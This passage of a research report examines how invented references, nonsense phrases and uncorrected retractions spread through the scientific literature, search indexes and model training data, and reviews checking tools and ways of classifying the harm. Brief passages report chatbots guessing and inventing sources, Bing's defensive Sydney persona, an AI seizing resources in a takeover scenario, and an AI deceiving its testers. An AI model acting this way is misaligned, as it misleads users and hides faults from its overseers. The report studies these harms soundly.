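Planted text can also influence models through training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites several studies in which models repeated errors from their training data. It also says that later stages of training reduce some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can correct for a misconception only if they know about it, so these later stages probably reduce errors about well-known subjects more than errors about obscure ones.

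Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients to limit the harm from the experiment, and warns that others could use the same approach maliciously. The experiment does not show how often this happens, or whether anyone made a medical decision because of the hoax.

### A phrase with no meaning

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonexistent technique, and nobody deliberately introduced the phrase into the scientific literature. Scientists do use *scanning* electron microscopes, which move a beam of electrons across a sample. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist, writing under a pseudonym, pointed out the phrase in a published paper in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent papers, searched for the phrase and found several more papers that used it, mostly by authors from Iran.

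Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across the page would have joined them. Readers of the report pointed out that the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, which could also explain the phrase.

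Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, think the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" arose twice, first from faulty scanning of two papers from the 1950s and later from mistranslation in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. Mistranslation seems the better explanation for the Iranian papers, because when the publisher MDPI corrected one affected article, it changed "vegetative" to "scanning", the word a Farsi-speaking author would have meant.

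Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3, from 2020, consistently continued with the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, still produced it. Based on what is known about each model's training data, the researchers concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl. But GPT-3 also has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and larger models memorize more rare text, so training data may not fully explain the difference.

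The experiment shows that a model will produce the phrase after the right lead-in, but not that any scientist got it from a model. By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers, and those from 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3. AI may have contributed to its spread in the 2020s, but so may the growth of paper mills. The paper in which the chemist noticed the phrase matched a Farsi advertisement for authorship.

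People also helped keep the phrase in print. Elsevier, which had published it in a 2024 paper, told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The structures were bacterial cellulose. Elsevier later issued a correction. Developers can't easily remove the phrase from training data, because a filter that deleted every page containing it would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

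### When a search confirms an invented work

Google Scholar can list a work that it has found only in other papers' bibliographies, as it did with the Williamson reference. Some of these entries are for real books and reports that exist only on paper, so a reader can't assume that every such entry is fake.

Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers. That share has risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives they studied.

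Three citations to an entry may not be independent confirmation that the work exists, because the title in all three papers may have come from the same model, or from one another. As these entries build up, software that relies on them, including Zhao and colleagues' check, will miss more invented works, so the measured rate of invented works could fall even while the true rate rises.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that future models will learn today's invented references, because developers train on the open-access papers that contain them. They support this with research on model collapse, which does not test whether a model memorizes particular references. Since models learn rare items poorly, they probably won't learn a reference invented in a single paper, but they might learn one that has been cited dozens of times.

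### Retracted papers in training data

Models can also learn errors that someone has already corrected. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found corrected errors from European Union laws and Internet standards, as well as retracted papers, in public training datasets. A correction to an EU law gives the replacement wording separately and leaves the original publication unchanged. Retractions often work similarly. The *Cureus* retraction notice has its own DOI, so a program that downloads the paper on dark circles does not automatically download the notice. A model learns the original text unless the people who build the dataset add the corrections.

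A chatbot may not repeat a retracted paper's claims even if the paper is in its training data. The model may have learned almost nothing from one paper, or the chatbot may search and find the retraction notice. But deleting the paper from the data would still leave its claims in other papers that cite it. Nearly all the papers that cited the omega-3 trial after its retraction left out the retraction, and a model can learn the trial's result from them.

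### Who chooses the sources?

Without telling anyone, AI companies can change which sources a chatbot consults when it retrieves information. Klonick and DiResta (2026) argue in *Invisible Source Skew* that these routine product decisions change what the public learns, even if nobody adds false material.

Their main example is the discussion site Reddit. From mid-July to August 7, 2026, it supplied 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers, one of the largest shares of any site. From August 14 to 17 it supplied 0.52%, a fall of 86%. These figures come from Promptwatch, a company that analyzes how often chatbots cite particular sites. The fall began the day ChatGPT changed how it sends out search queries, but nobody outside OpenAI knows the cause. Reddit's share had also fallen in September 2025, from about 10% to 2%. After weeks of study, some outside analysts traced that drop to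 a change in Google's search engine that limited how many results other companies' software could collect at once.

The answers may have become better or worse, since nobody checks most Reddit posts for accuracy. Klonick and DiResta argue that users can't tell that the mix of sources has changed. They acknowledge that newspapers and libraries have always selected what people read, but readers could see who was choosing. When a chatbot lists its sources, a user can check one answer but can't notice which sources have disappeared from millions of other answers.

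The same argument applies to training data that only one company can get. In August 2026, Google bid $10 million and won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records, including about 100 million emails. A model that learned about business from such records would learn mainly from companies that failed. This example is more speculative because the sale was not yet final and Klonick and DiResta do not know how Google would use the records.

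The evidence on Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, is stronger. By one estimate, AI systems' answers have cited it roughly 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. The share of answers that rely on Grokipedia can't be calculated without the total number examined, but the citations do show text passing from one company's model to another's on a large scale, with no human author in between.

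Grokipedia also appears to have stopped updating its articles on April 24, 2026. Until then, its software typically decided on a suggested edit in about three minutes. An analysis of more than 34,000 pages found no decisions for over three months after that date, with more than 13,000 suggestions still waiting. In late August the site still described SpaceX as a private company and the actor Vincent Pastore as alive. These statements were correct in April but had since become false, and chatbots could still cite them.

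### Which links have people demonstrated?

| Step | Demonstrated | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A shared source records a false item | A server posted the bixonimania preprints, and journals print invented references | |
| A search index lists it | Google Scholar has entries for nonexistent works | |
| A chatbot repeats it after a search | ChatGPT confirmed the nonexistent Williamson article and pointed to a page that cited it | The first chatbot answers about bixonimania came from searches |
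| A model learns it in training | GPT-3 completes old papers with "vegetative electron microscopy" | GPT-3 learned the phrase from Common Crawl |
| A person publishes a chatbot's false output | An author of the dental paper said a language model had suggested its nonexistent reference | Authors got bixonimania or the microscopy phrase from a chatbot |

None of these cases shows a single item making a full loop between people and AI systems. Such loops would be hard to document even if they were common, because authors seldom say how they found a reference and their conversations with chatbots are private.

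### Where good sources break the circuit

A chatbot can stop passing on false material by opening the original document instead of relying on pages that mention it. If a reference is invented, the chatbot will find no document to open. In the case of bixonimania, reading the methods section would have been enough to show that the material was false.

Retrieval can also bring in corrections that a model missed in training. The EU's legal website publishes consolidated versions of laws that include corrections, so a chatbot that looks up the current version gets the right text even if its model learned the wrong one. A chatbot can similarly check whether a scientific paper has been retracted by using Retraction Watch's database, which the reference registry Crossref now distributes.

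Adding a search function does not by itself prevent invented references. Zhao and colleagues suggest that new AI search tools and research assistants may even have contributed to the rapid growth in such references from mid-2024, by automating citations. Their data can't separate the effect of the tools' error rate from that of the growing number of people using them.

Restricting a chatbot to peer-reviewed sources would have excluded the blog posts and preprints about bixonimania, but the chatbot could still have found the disease in *Cureus* from November 2024 until the retraction in March 2026.

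## What repairs the record, and how well does it work?

### Retraction and correction

Retraction is the main formal remedy for a bad paper, and publishers differ widely in how quickly they use it. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) compared 46,087 retractions. The median time from publication to retraction was 41 days for the engineering society IEEE, about 1.5 to 2.5 years for large commercial publishers such as Elsevier and Wiley, and 4.3 years for the nonprofit PLoS. But the notices for 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions give little or no information, so a reader who relied on one of those papers often can't tell whether the data were wrong or the text was copied. These figures also leave out bad papers that were never retracted.

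*Retractions in Rheumatology* counts 18 retracted articles in that specialty in 2000–2009 and 207 in 2020–2023. The median time to retraction fell only from 21 months to 17, so a typical retracted paper still circulated for almost as long before it was withdrawn.

Publishers can retract in bulk when many papers share a fault. After Wiley bought the publisher Hindawi, investigations led to mass retractions, and Hindawi's total has reached 320 per 10,000 papers, compared with about four at Elsevier. Bulk retraction suits organized fraud, where one corrupt editor or reused image can lead investigators to a whole group of papers. It helps much less when thousands of unrelated authors have each left one invented reference in an otherwise ordinary paper. Even against paper mills, retractions are falling behind, according to growth rates calculated by Richardson and colleagues. *Fighting coordinated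 publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (Retraction Watch, 2025) quotes one of the study's authors comparing the effort to using a spoon.

A retraction also has to reach the people who use the paper. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* followed 397 randomly chosen retracted papers and found that other works had cited 53% of them a year or more after retraction. The median paper had one such citation, and one paper had 637. OpenAlex, a free database, correctly marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so authors and journals could easily have found the retractions. Software can check every new bibliography against such a database. According to Naddaf and Quill, Cabanac helped build a tool that does this for scientists at the French research agency CNRS.

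Finding bad papers that nobody has reported is harder. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) tested whether papers that cite retracted work are more likely to be retracted. Of the 1,000 papers that ranked highest on this measure, about nine were later retracted, roughly 22 times the normal rate. An editor who investigated all 1,000 would waste most of the effort, unless many of the others also deserved retraction.

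### Replication

Repeating a study can expose faults that readers can't see in the paper, such as a chance result or invented patients. It is also the most expensive check. In the best-known attempt, published in 2015, some 270 researchers in the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant effects appeared in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the repetitions. A failed repetition doesn't prove that the first result was false, because the second team may have been unlucky or changed something important.

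Reanalyzing public data costs far less than collecting new data, and anyone can download the survey data used in the formulaic health papers. But a reanalysis can repair the record only if readers notice it, and few researchers had cited the careful reanalysis of vitamin D and depression.

### Checking references before review

Automated reference checkers look up each reference in scholarly databases and on the web, then compare its title, authors and other details with what they find. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) tested their checker, CiteTracer, on 957 references that conference organizers had judged to be fabricated. It flagged 97.1% and marked the rest as uncertain. Most of the references came from 647 submissions that ICLR had rejected for its 2026 meeting, about 3% of all it received.

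That test contained no sound references, so it can't measure how often CiteTracer would wrongly flag a careful author's references. In a separate test on PDF files, CiteTracer classed 69 of 1,015 sound references (6.8%) as hallucinated.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared its own checker with others on references from real manuscripts. It counted a reference as faulty if any main detail was wrong, so not all of the faulty references were invented.

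| Checker | Share of 467 faulty references caught | Share of 2,889 sound references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% |

GPTZero's 47% is hard to reconcile with the 1.3% of citations it flagged for ICLR. The references in the test may have been unusually messy, or the company may filter its flags more strictly for conferences. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the sound references in an artificial test set but almost half of those in this test. A checker's score on tidy data is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle real bibliographies.

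Even a 5% false alarm rate produces mostly false flags when invented references are rare. Suppose 400 of 100,000 references are invented, about the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. A checker with CiteAudit's error rates would catch 380 of them but also flag about 5,100 sound ones, so only about one flag in 15 would be right. A journal editor could manage the two or three false flags in a paper with 50 references, but a conference with 20,000 such submissions would have about 50,000 to look up.

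Publishers therefore still check by hand. Frontiers told Naddaf and Quill that its software finds possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, and that some turn out to be harmless. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, looks up suspicious references herself. In January 2026, she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because they contained fake references. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the hallucinated references don't affect the conclusions.

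Authors can run the same checks before they submit, when mistakes are easiest to fix. But careless authors can replace each flagged reference with a real paper they haven't read. There would then be fewer invented references but more real ones that don't support the claims they're cited for.

### arXiv's rules

arXiv has tried to discourage bad submissions as well as filter them. Since October 2025, its computer science section has accepted survey articles only after peer review. This costs arXiv little, but it passes the work to journals and conferences whose reviewers are already overloaded, and it delays good surveys in fields that change quickly.

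According to The Decoder, arXiv also threatens to ban authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, including hallucinated references. The threat deters people only if they expect to be caught, and arXiv's moderators do not check reference lists systematically. Automated checks would make the threat more credible, and they cost about four cents a paper in Russinovich and colleagues' audit. Someone would still have to confirm each case, because a software error could otherwise get an author banned for a year. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, which is too early to show whether the survey rule has had any effect.

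### Records of origin and old archives

A record of origin states who or what made a file and how it has changed since. Cameras and editing software can attach one to an image, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. This works less well for text, because copying a paragraph doesn't copy the record. AI developers can instead watermark text by making a model favor certain words in a pattern that software can detect. But rewriting weakens the pattern, and a paper mill can choose a model that has no watermark. Neither method shows whether the content is true.

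Labels that record what happened to a document after publication may be more useful. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* showed five language models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages from European Union laws and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version carried its date and a note saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. This was an easy test because the label almost gives away the answer, but it shows that models can use such information. The study did not test whether labels in training data would also help.

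Archives from before ChatGPT's release contain very little AI text, which makes them valuable for training models and as a baseline for research, but they still contain older errors. Of 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022, the same study found about 12,200 in a public collection of scientific text for training language models. For 79% of the papers it found, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

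### AI systems that look for errors

AI systems have become much better at finding errors in manuscripts. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 83 papers with 91 errors that the authors had acknowledged and that were serious enough for a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the 91.

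About a year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) tested a newer system on 29 errors from that collection, all in equations or proofs. The system divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones. Separate AI agents check each part, and another combines their reports and uses Google searches to remove false objections. The system found 89.7% of the errors, while the underlying model found 55.2% when given a single request.

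The improvement is smaller than these percentages suggest. With four attempts, o3 had already found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors in the full collection. Its overall score was low partly because it found none of the duplicated images. The Google team also accepted any description equivalent to the known error, while Son and colleagues required the location to match.

Jayaram and colleagues do not report how many of the errors their tool flagged were not real, but their survey of authors gives a rough indication. Google offered the tool to authors before they submitted to ICML or to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. Of the authors who answered the survey, 65% at ICML and 56% at STOC rated the feedback as mostly or entirely factual. About a third at ICML and an eighth at STOC said it had found a theoretical problem that took more than an hour to fix. The tool reviewed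 over 4,700 submissions, but only 857 authors answered, so satisfied users may be overrepresented.

AI can also check papers that are already in print. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker on GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers, looking only for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries. It flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. The researchers examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the average paper contains about

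4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes.

Most of the mistakes the checker identified were minor, and it could propose a correct fix for 75.8% of them. Flagged mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the increase, because the number also rose when the checker covered only the first ten pages. Careless use of AI may have contributed, but so may rushed deadlines in a fast-growing field.

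Asking a model whether a paper has errors doesn't help an editor decide what to reject, because nearly every paper contains some mistake. Editors need to know which errors change a paper's conclusions. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), one open model flagged "clear errors" in almost all the published articles it was given. Many of these were probably false alarms, but a perfect checker might also have flagged most of the articles.

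AI checkers also have trouble detecting what a paper leaves out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together found 93. The other seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure, and no system flagged this. Such omissions can hide p-hacking. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many of those unrelated to the planted errors were correct.

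### Does the source support the claim?

Software that tests a claim against its source is much less developed, although citations that don't support their claims are probably more common than invented references. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. A sentence may combine several claims, include details that the source wasn't meant to support, or describe the subject from a different angle than the source does. For example, a sentence might say that opioid prescriptions rose in the 1990s because doctors believed addiction was rare, and cite Porter and Jick's 1980 letter. The letter can't support the claim about prescriptions, and it supports the one about addiction only for hospital patients. The software has to separate these claims before it can check any of them.

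*RefVerifier* (2026) presents a tool that extracts each cited claim, retrieves the source if it is freely available, finds the relevant passage and gives a verdict. It takes a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, and its verdicts on real manuscripts matched the expected ones 71% of the time. That may be too low to be useful. If 20% of citations misreport their source, as in the 2003 survey of medical journals, a program that approved every citation would be right 80% of the time. This comparison is rough, since the manuscripts may have contained more errors and the tool may have more than two possible verdicts. The tool also needs legal access to the full text of each source, and many papers are behind paywalls.

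### Where checking is as cheap as producing

Mathematicians can now have a computer check an argument about as easily as an AI system produces it. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. It came with a proof that the Lean proof checker had verified, so other researchers did not have to trust the company or wait for referees. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that some of them posted simpler proofs within days.

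Lean can check every step of a proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the authors say it means, and to judge matters outside the proof, such as whom the authors should have cited. The same month, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. An expert committee accepted it, but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

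Software comes closest to mathematics because other programs can test it, though passing tests proves less than a formal proof does. Medicine, laboratory biology, psychology, economics and history have no equivalent. A formal proof contains everything needed to check it, but readers cannot verify a clinical trial's results from the report alone.

Ma wants to bring part of this advantage to other fields through *blueprints*, which authors would publish alongside their papers. A blueprint is a diagram of an argument. Separate boxes hold claims, evidence and assumptions, and labeled arrows show which of them support or contradict others. The idea comes from a tool mathematicians use to divide a long proof into small pieces so many people can work on it at once.

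A blueprint could break down the claim that opioids rarely cause addiction in patients treated at home. One box could hold the four cases in Porter and Jick's letter, and another the assumption that hospital patients face the same risk as patients at home. A reader could challenge that assumption without studying the rest of the paper. Software can also find gaps, such as a claim marked as supported with no evidence attached.

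However, a blueprint is as easy to fabricate as a paper, and an author can hide the weakest step inside one vague box. Ma acknowledges both problems, and also that interpretive research may not fit the format. Nobody has yet tested whether blueprints save reviewers more time than authors spend making them. Ma expects AI agents to do much of the drafting. But if an agent can draft a blueprint from a finished paper, a reviewer's agent can too, so the author's version is useful mainly when it records something the paper leaves out.

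### Would better models solve the problem?

Better models could prevent many errors if they admitted when they did not know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on factual questions it can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models, so ability alone does not stop a model from guessing. Gemini's low rates suggest that developers can greatly reduce guessing if they make it a priority.

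These rates do not measure how often the models invent references. The test asks for facts, not sources, and the rate leaves out every question that the model answers correctly. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest makes about six errors, the same as one that answers 45 correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest. People who ask for references often use a model with web search, which also changes the error rate. A model that never invents a reference can still attach a real one to the wrong claim.

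Even a model that never made mistakes would leave existing errors in place, and Ma's point about paper mills' incentives would still apply.

### Which repairs can keep up?

A repair can keep up with a growing literature if software does nearly all of the work.

| Repair | How much can software do? | What still takes people's time? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding citations of retracted papers | Nearly all of it | Deciding whether a citation is legitimate |
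| Looking up references | Most of it | Confirming the flags |
| Checking formal proofs | Nearly all of it | Confirming what the formal statement means |
| Finding errors in a paper's text | A growing share | Confirming errors and judging whether they matter |
| Testing claims against sources | Some of it, unreliably | Reading the sources |
| Retraction | Finding candidates | Investigating and hearing the authors |
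| Replication | Reanalyzing public data | Repeating experiments and trials |

Optimists expect checking tools to catch up with AI-written errors and then clean up the older record. This seems likely for references and calculations. The tools are cheap, have improved quickly, and work on old papers too. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found mistakes in papers from 2018 that human reviewers had passed. References and calculations in the literature could become more accurate than they were before ChatGPT.

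Finding errors does not correct them, though. Bianchi and colleagues' checker raised roughly 11,650 flags, and the team examined 316 of them. When the *Lancet* audit ended, publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of the papers with fabricated references. In the accumulation model, better detection raises the share of errors that people correct only if journals also act faster on the errors found.

Pessimists expect the tools to catch only the easiest errors, and they seem to be right that the tools will miss invented data, unreported analyses and misused sources. A broken reference or an impossible average is now a sign that an editor should look more closely at a paper. Such signs will become rarer as authors use the same tools to remove detectable errors before submitting, even if the research is no better.

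## Is this a distinct kind of AI harm?

Most repairs to the record need someone to fund them and take responsibility, and how governments and researchers classify the harm partly determines who does. A harm deserves its own category if it differs from related harms in what causes it, whom it hurts, how it develops, or what prevents it. AI-designed pathogens and biased hiring software differ in all four ways. Unreliable material in shared sources is harder to classify, because paper mills, careless authors and chatbots that guess all add to it.

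### Where existing lists put it

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents a database of more than 1,700 risks, collected from 74 earlier lists and sorted into 24 subdomains. One subdomain, "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality", seems to fit by its title, but its definition describes filter bubbles, in which personalized AI misinformation shows people only what matches their existing beliefs. An invented reference in a medical journal causes a different harm, because it misleads every reader in the same way instead of giving different people different pictures of the world.

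The database also sorts risks by whether a person or an AI system caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. This works well for an AI-written scam email, but less well when an author asks a chatbot for a reference and publishes an invented one, because both the author and the AI system contributed to the error.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews the scientific evidence for policymakers, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A summary page from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also titled *International AI safety report 2026*, lists misleading information among the malfunctions. The full report's chapter on systemic risks has one section on labor markets and one on human autonomy. According to Computer Weekly, the autonomy section warns that relying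 on AI can weaken memory and critical thinking and encourage people to accept whatever a machine suggests.

Between them, these headings cover most of the separate pieces of the problem but not the build-up itself.

| Example | MIT AI Risk Initiative | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a reference | False or misleading information | Malfunctions |
| A paper mill sells fake papers | Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Malicious use |
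| Programmers stop answering questions in public | Devaluation of human effort | Human autonomy, at a stretch |
| Unreliable papers build up faster than journals correct them | "Pollution", by its title only | No heading of its own |

A newer list, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), treats "Information Integrity Risks" as a separate class and rates the harm as already substantial. Part of its evidence comes from a database of AI incidents kept by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Incident records suit fraud and cyberattacks, which have a date and a victim. An editor who finds one fake reference is unlikely to report it as an incident, so such records would miss most of the gradual damage.

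*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated the 24 MIT subdomains in three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. They rated false information among the five most severe risks of the next five years. They gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. False information was not one of those five. These figures summarize opinions, and because "false information" also includes a chatbot giving one patient bad advice, they don't show how seriously the experts take slow damage to shared sources.

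### Epistemic security and epistemic risk

Other researchers start from what is damaged. In 2020, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues wrote a report on "epistemic security" and threats to informed decision-making in democracies. The Strategist's *Protecting truth in the era of AI mediation* defines epistemic security as "the integrity of the processes through which societies determine what is true". Peer review and Wikipedia's patrols are such processes, so the term covers damage to them. But it also covers propaganda, censorship and campaigns to discredit experts, with or without AI, so it identifies what needs protection rather than a particular kind of AI harm.

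Seger is also a co-author of a paper that deals specifically with AI. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, define such risks as dangers to people's ability, as a society, to hold true beliefs, think clearly and keep their sources of information sound. They describe three main mechanisms:

- **Persuasion and manipulation.** People can use AI to deceive others for money or political gain. A chatbot can also do harm unintentionally, for example by agreeing with whatever a user believes.
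- **Cognitive offloading.** People hand their thinking to AI and may lose the ability to do it themselves.
- **Feedback loops.** People and AI systems draw on each other's output, which narrows the range of ideas available to both.

Cognitive offloading helps explain why authors publish references they haven't checked and why programmers stop posting answers. Material also circulates between people and models in feedback loops, although Yang and colleagues emphasize the loss of variety more than the spread of errors. Persuasion matters less here, since a fake reference usually goes uncorrected because nobody looks it up.

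The simplest kind of pollution requires none of the three mechanisms Yang and colleagues describe. A paper mill that sells a thousand worthless papers makes the literature worse even if it persuades nobody, weakens nobody's skills and never reaches a model's training data. Their category is wide enough to include this harm, but their mechanisms leave out the fact that writing a paper can take far less effort than checking it.

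### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) classifies harms by how they unfold over time. An existential risk is one that could lead to human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Most writers have imagined a *decisive* event, such as a superintelligent AI system seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

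A decisive catastrophe begins with one system that can reach almost everything, while an accumulative one begins with many systems, each affecting only part of society, and becomes dangerous when their effects reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative kind to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have been getting worse for years. Part of this is "epistemic insecurity", the decay of shared ways to verify information as synthetic material becomes harder to tell from authentic documents. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, and distrust from earlier disinformation makes it harder to restore order.

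The decay of shared sources is like this path in that it happens in small steps and has many contributors. But Kasirzadeh's hypothesis explains how a civilization might collapse, and the loss of reliable knowledge is only one contributing cause. The scientific literature could get worse for decades, and patients could die because of bad guidelines, without a collapse. The climate comparison is also limited because a ton of carbon dioxide has much the same effect whoever emits it, while one false paper may go unread and another may influence doctors for thirty years, as Porter and Jick's letter did. Counting false papers is therefore a much less accurate way to gauge the damage than measuring emissions is.

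### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe another slow path. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. For instance, a state that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to educate workers and listen to them. If AI takes over the work, that reason weakens, and people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system ever rebels.

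Kulveit and colleagues focus on the economy, culture and the state, and mention research only as a field to which similar arguments might apply. Scientists have had a practical incentive to keep the literature accurate, because an error can ruin their own experiments. That incentive might weaken if AI systems did most of the reading and writing, but it would not disappear, since an AI system also needs accurate sources to design an experiment that works.

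Their discussion of culture comes closest to the problem of polluted sources. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional, defensive persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the persona became part of the text that developers used to train later models. Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, could then start behaving like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the path through public text resembles the one that "vegetative electron microscopy" probably took.

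Disempowerment and pollution can occur separately. If AI systems produced research that nobody could follow, people could lose control of it even if it were entirely accurate. The literature could fill with errors while people kept full control of every journal and laboratory.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people have historically resisted, regulated and fought over technologies. The objection is persuasive here because Wikipedia's editors banned AI-written text, arXiv restricted survey articles, and conferences rejected hundreds of papers for fake references or misuse of AI in reviewing. These responses may not keep up with the damage, but a forecast that left them out would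 be too pessimistic.

### The argument for a separate category

In a March 2026 draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue that some harms appear only when many uses of AI add up. They give the example of a government agency that invites public comments. Officials have long treated a well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cares about the subject. If everyone uses AI to write, that sign becomes useless, even if every letter comes from a real citizen and contains nothing false. One of the seven dangers they describe is an "epistemic flood", in which producing plausible material becomes far easier than checking and correcting it. They expect this danger to persist however well developers train their models to behave.

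The case for treating damage to shared sources as a separate category of AI harm is that no single act causes it, nobody has to intend it, it harms a common good, and it weakens the means of detecting it.

The claim that no single act does the damage fits invented references well but organized fraud less well. Zhao and colleagues found most invented references in papers with only a few each, and a single invented reference rarely matters much. But a few dozen editors at *PLOS ONE* handled a large share of its retracted articles, so removing those editors could have prevented much of the damage. A single well-placed error can also do a lot of harm.

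The damage can also occur without anyone intending it. In the case of the retracted commentary on the aging brain, the only aim was to get a formatted bibliography. But many people do intend the damage. Paper mills knowingly sell worthless work, and *Misinformation as strategy* (Ecker, Spearing and colleagues, 2026) describes misinformation meant to erode shared standards of truth as well as to mislead. Lack of intent is therefore common in this harm but does not define it. It matters mainly for practical reasons, because punishment deters fraudsters more than it helps people who don't know that a reference is fake.

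The loss falls largely on a common good. Suppose an author saves two hours by not checking a reference list, and 100 readers later spend three minutes each looking for a paper that doesn't exist. The readers lose five hours in total, but none loses enough to complain. This feature is not unusual, since the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study saw a similar mismatch across AI risks in general, with users and the public most exposed and developers and governments most responsible for acting. Some of the losses also fall on particular groups, such as readers of Greenlandic who found their encyclopedia full of faulty translations.

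This harm is distinct mainly because it damages the means of detecting it, whereas an AI-assisted burglary doesn't make later burglaries harder to count. As nonexistent works gain entries in Google Scholar, for instance, audits that rely on it will miss more of them. Reviewers who let a model write their reviews may also miss the same errors as authors who used the same model.

Even so, the impairment is partial. A checker can look up a reference in several independent databases, and Lean can verify a proof even if the journals have become unreliable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes too far when it predicts that verification will become "exponentially harder" as models improve, because checking references, calculations and formal proofs has become easier. This feature isn't unique, since an AI system that deceives its testers also hides the evidence of its own faults, but it is unusual that the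 evidence can decay without anyone hiding it.

### Is it just an old problem?

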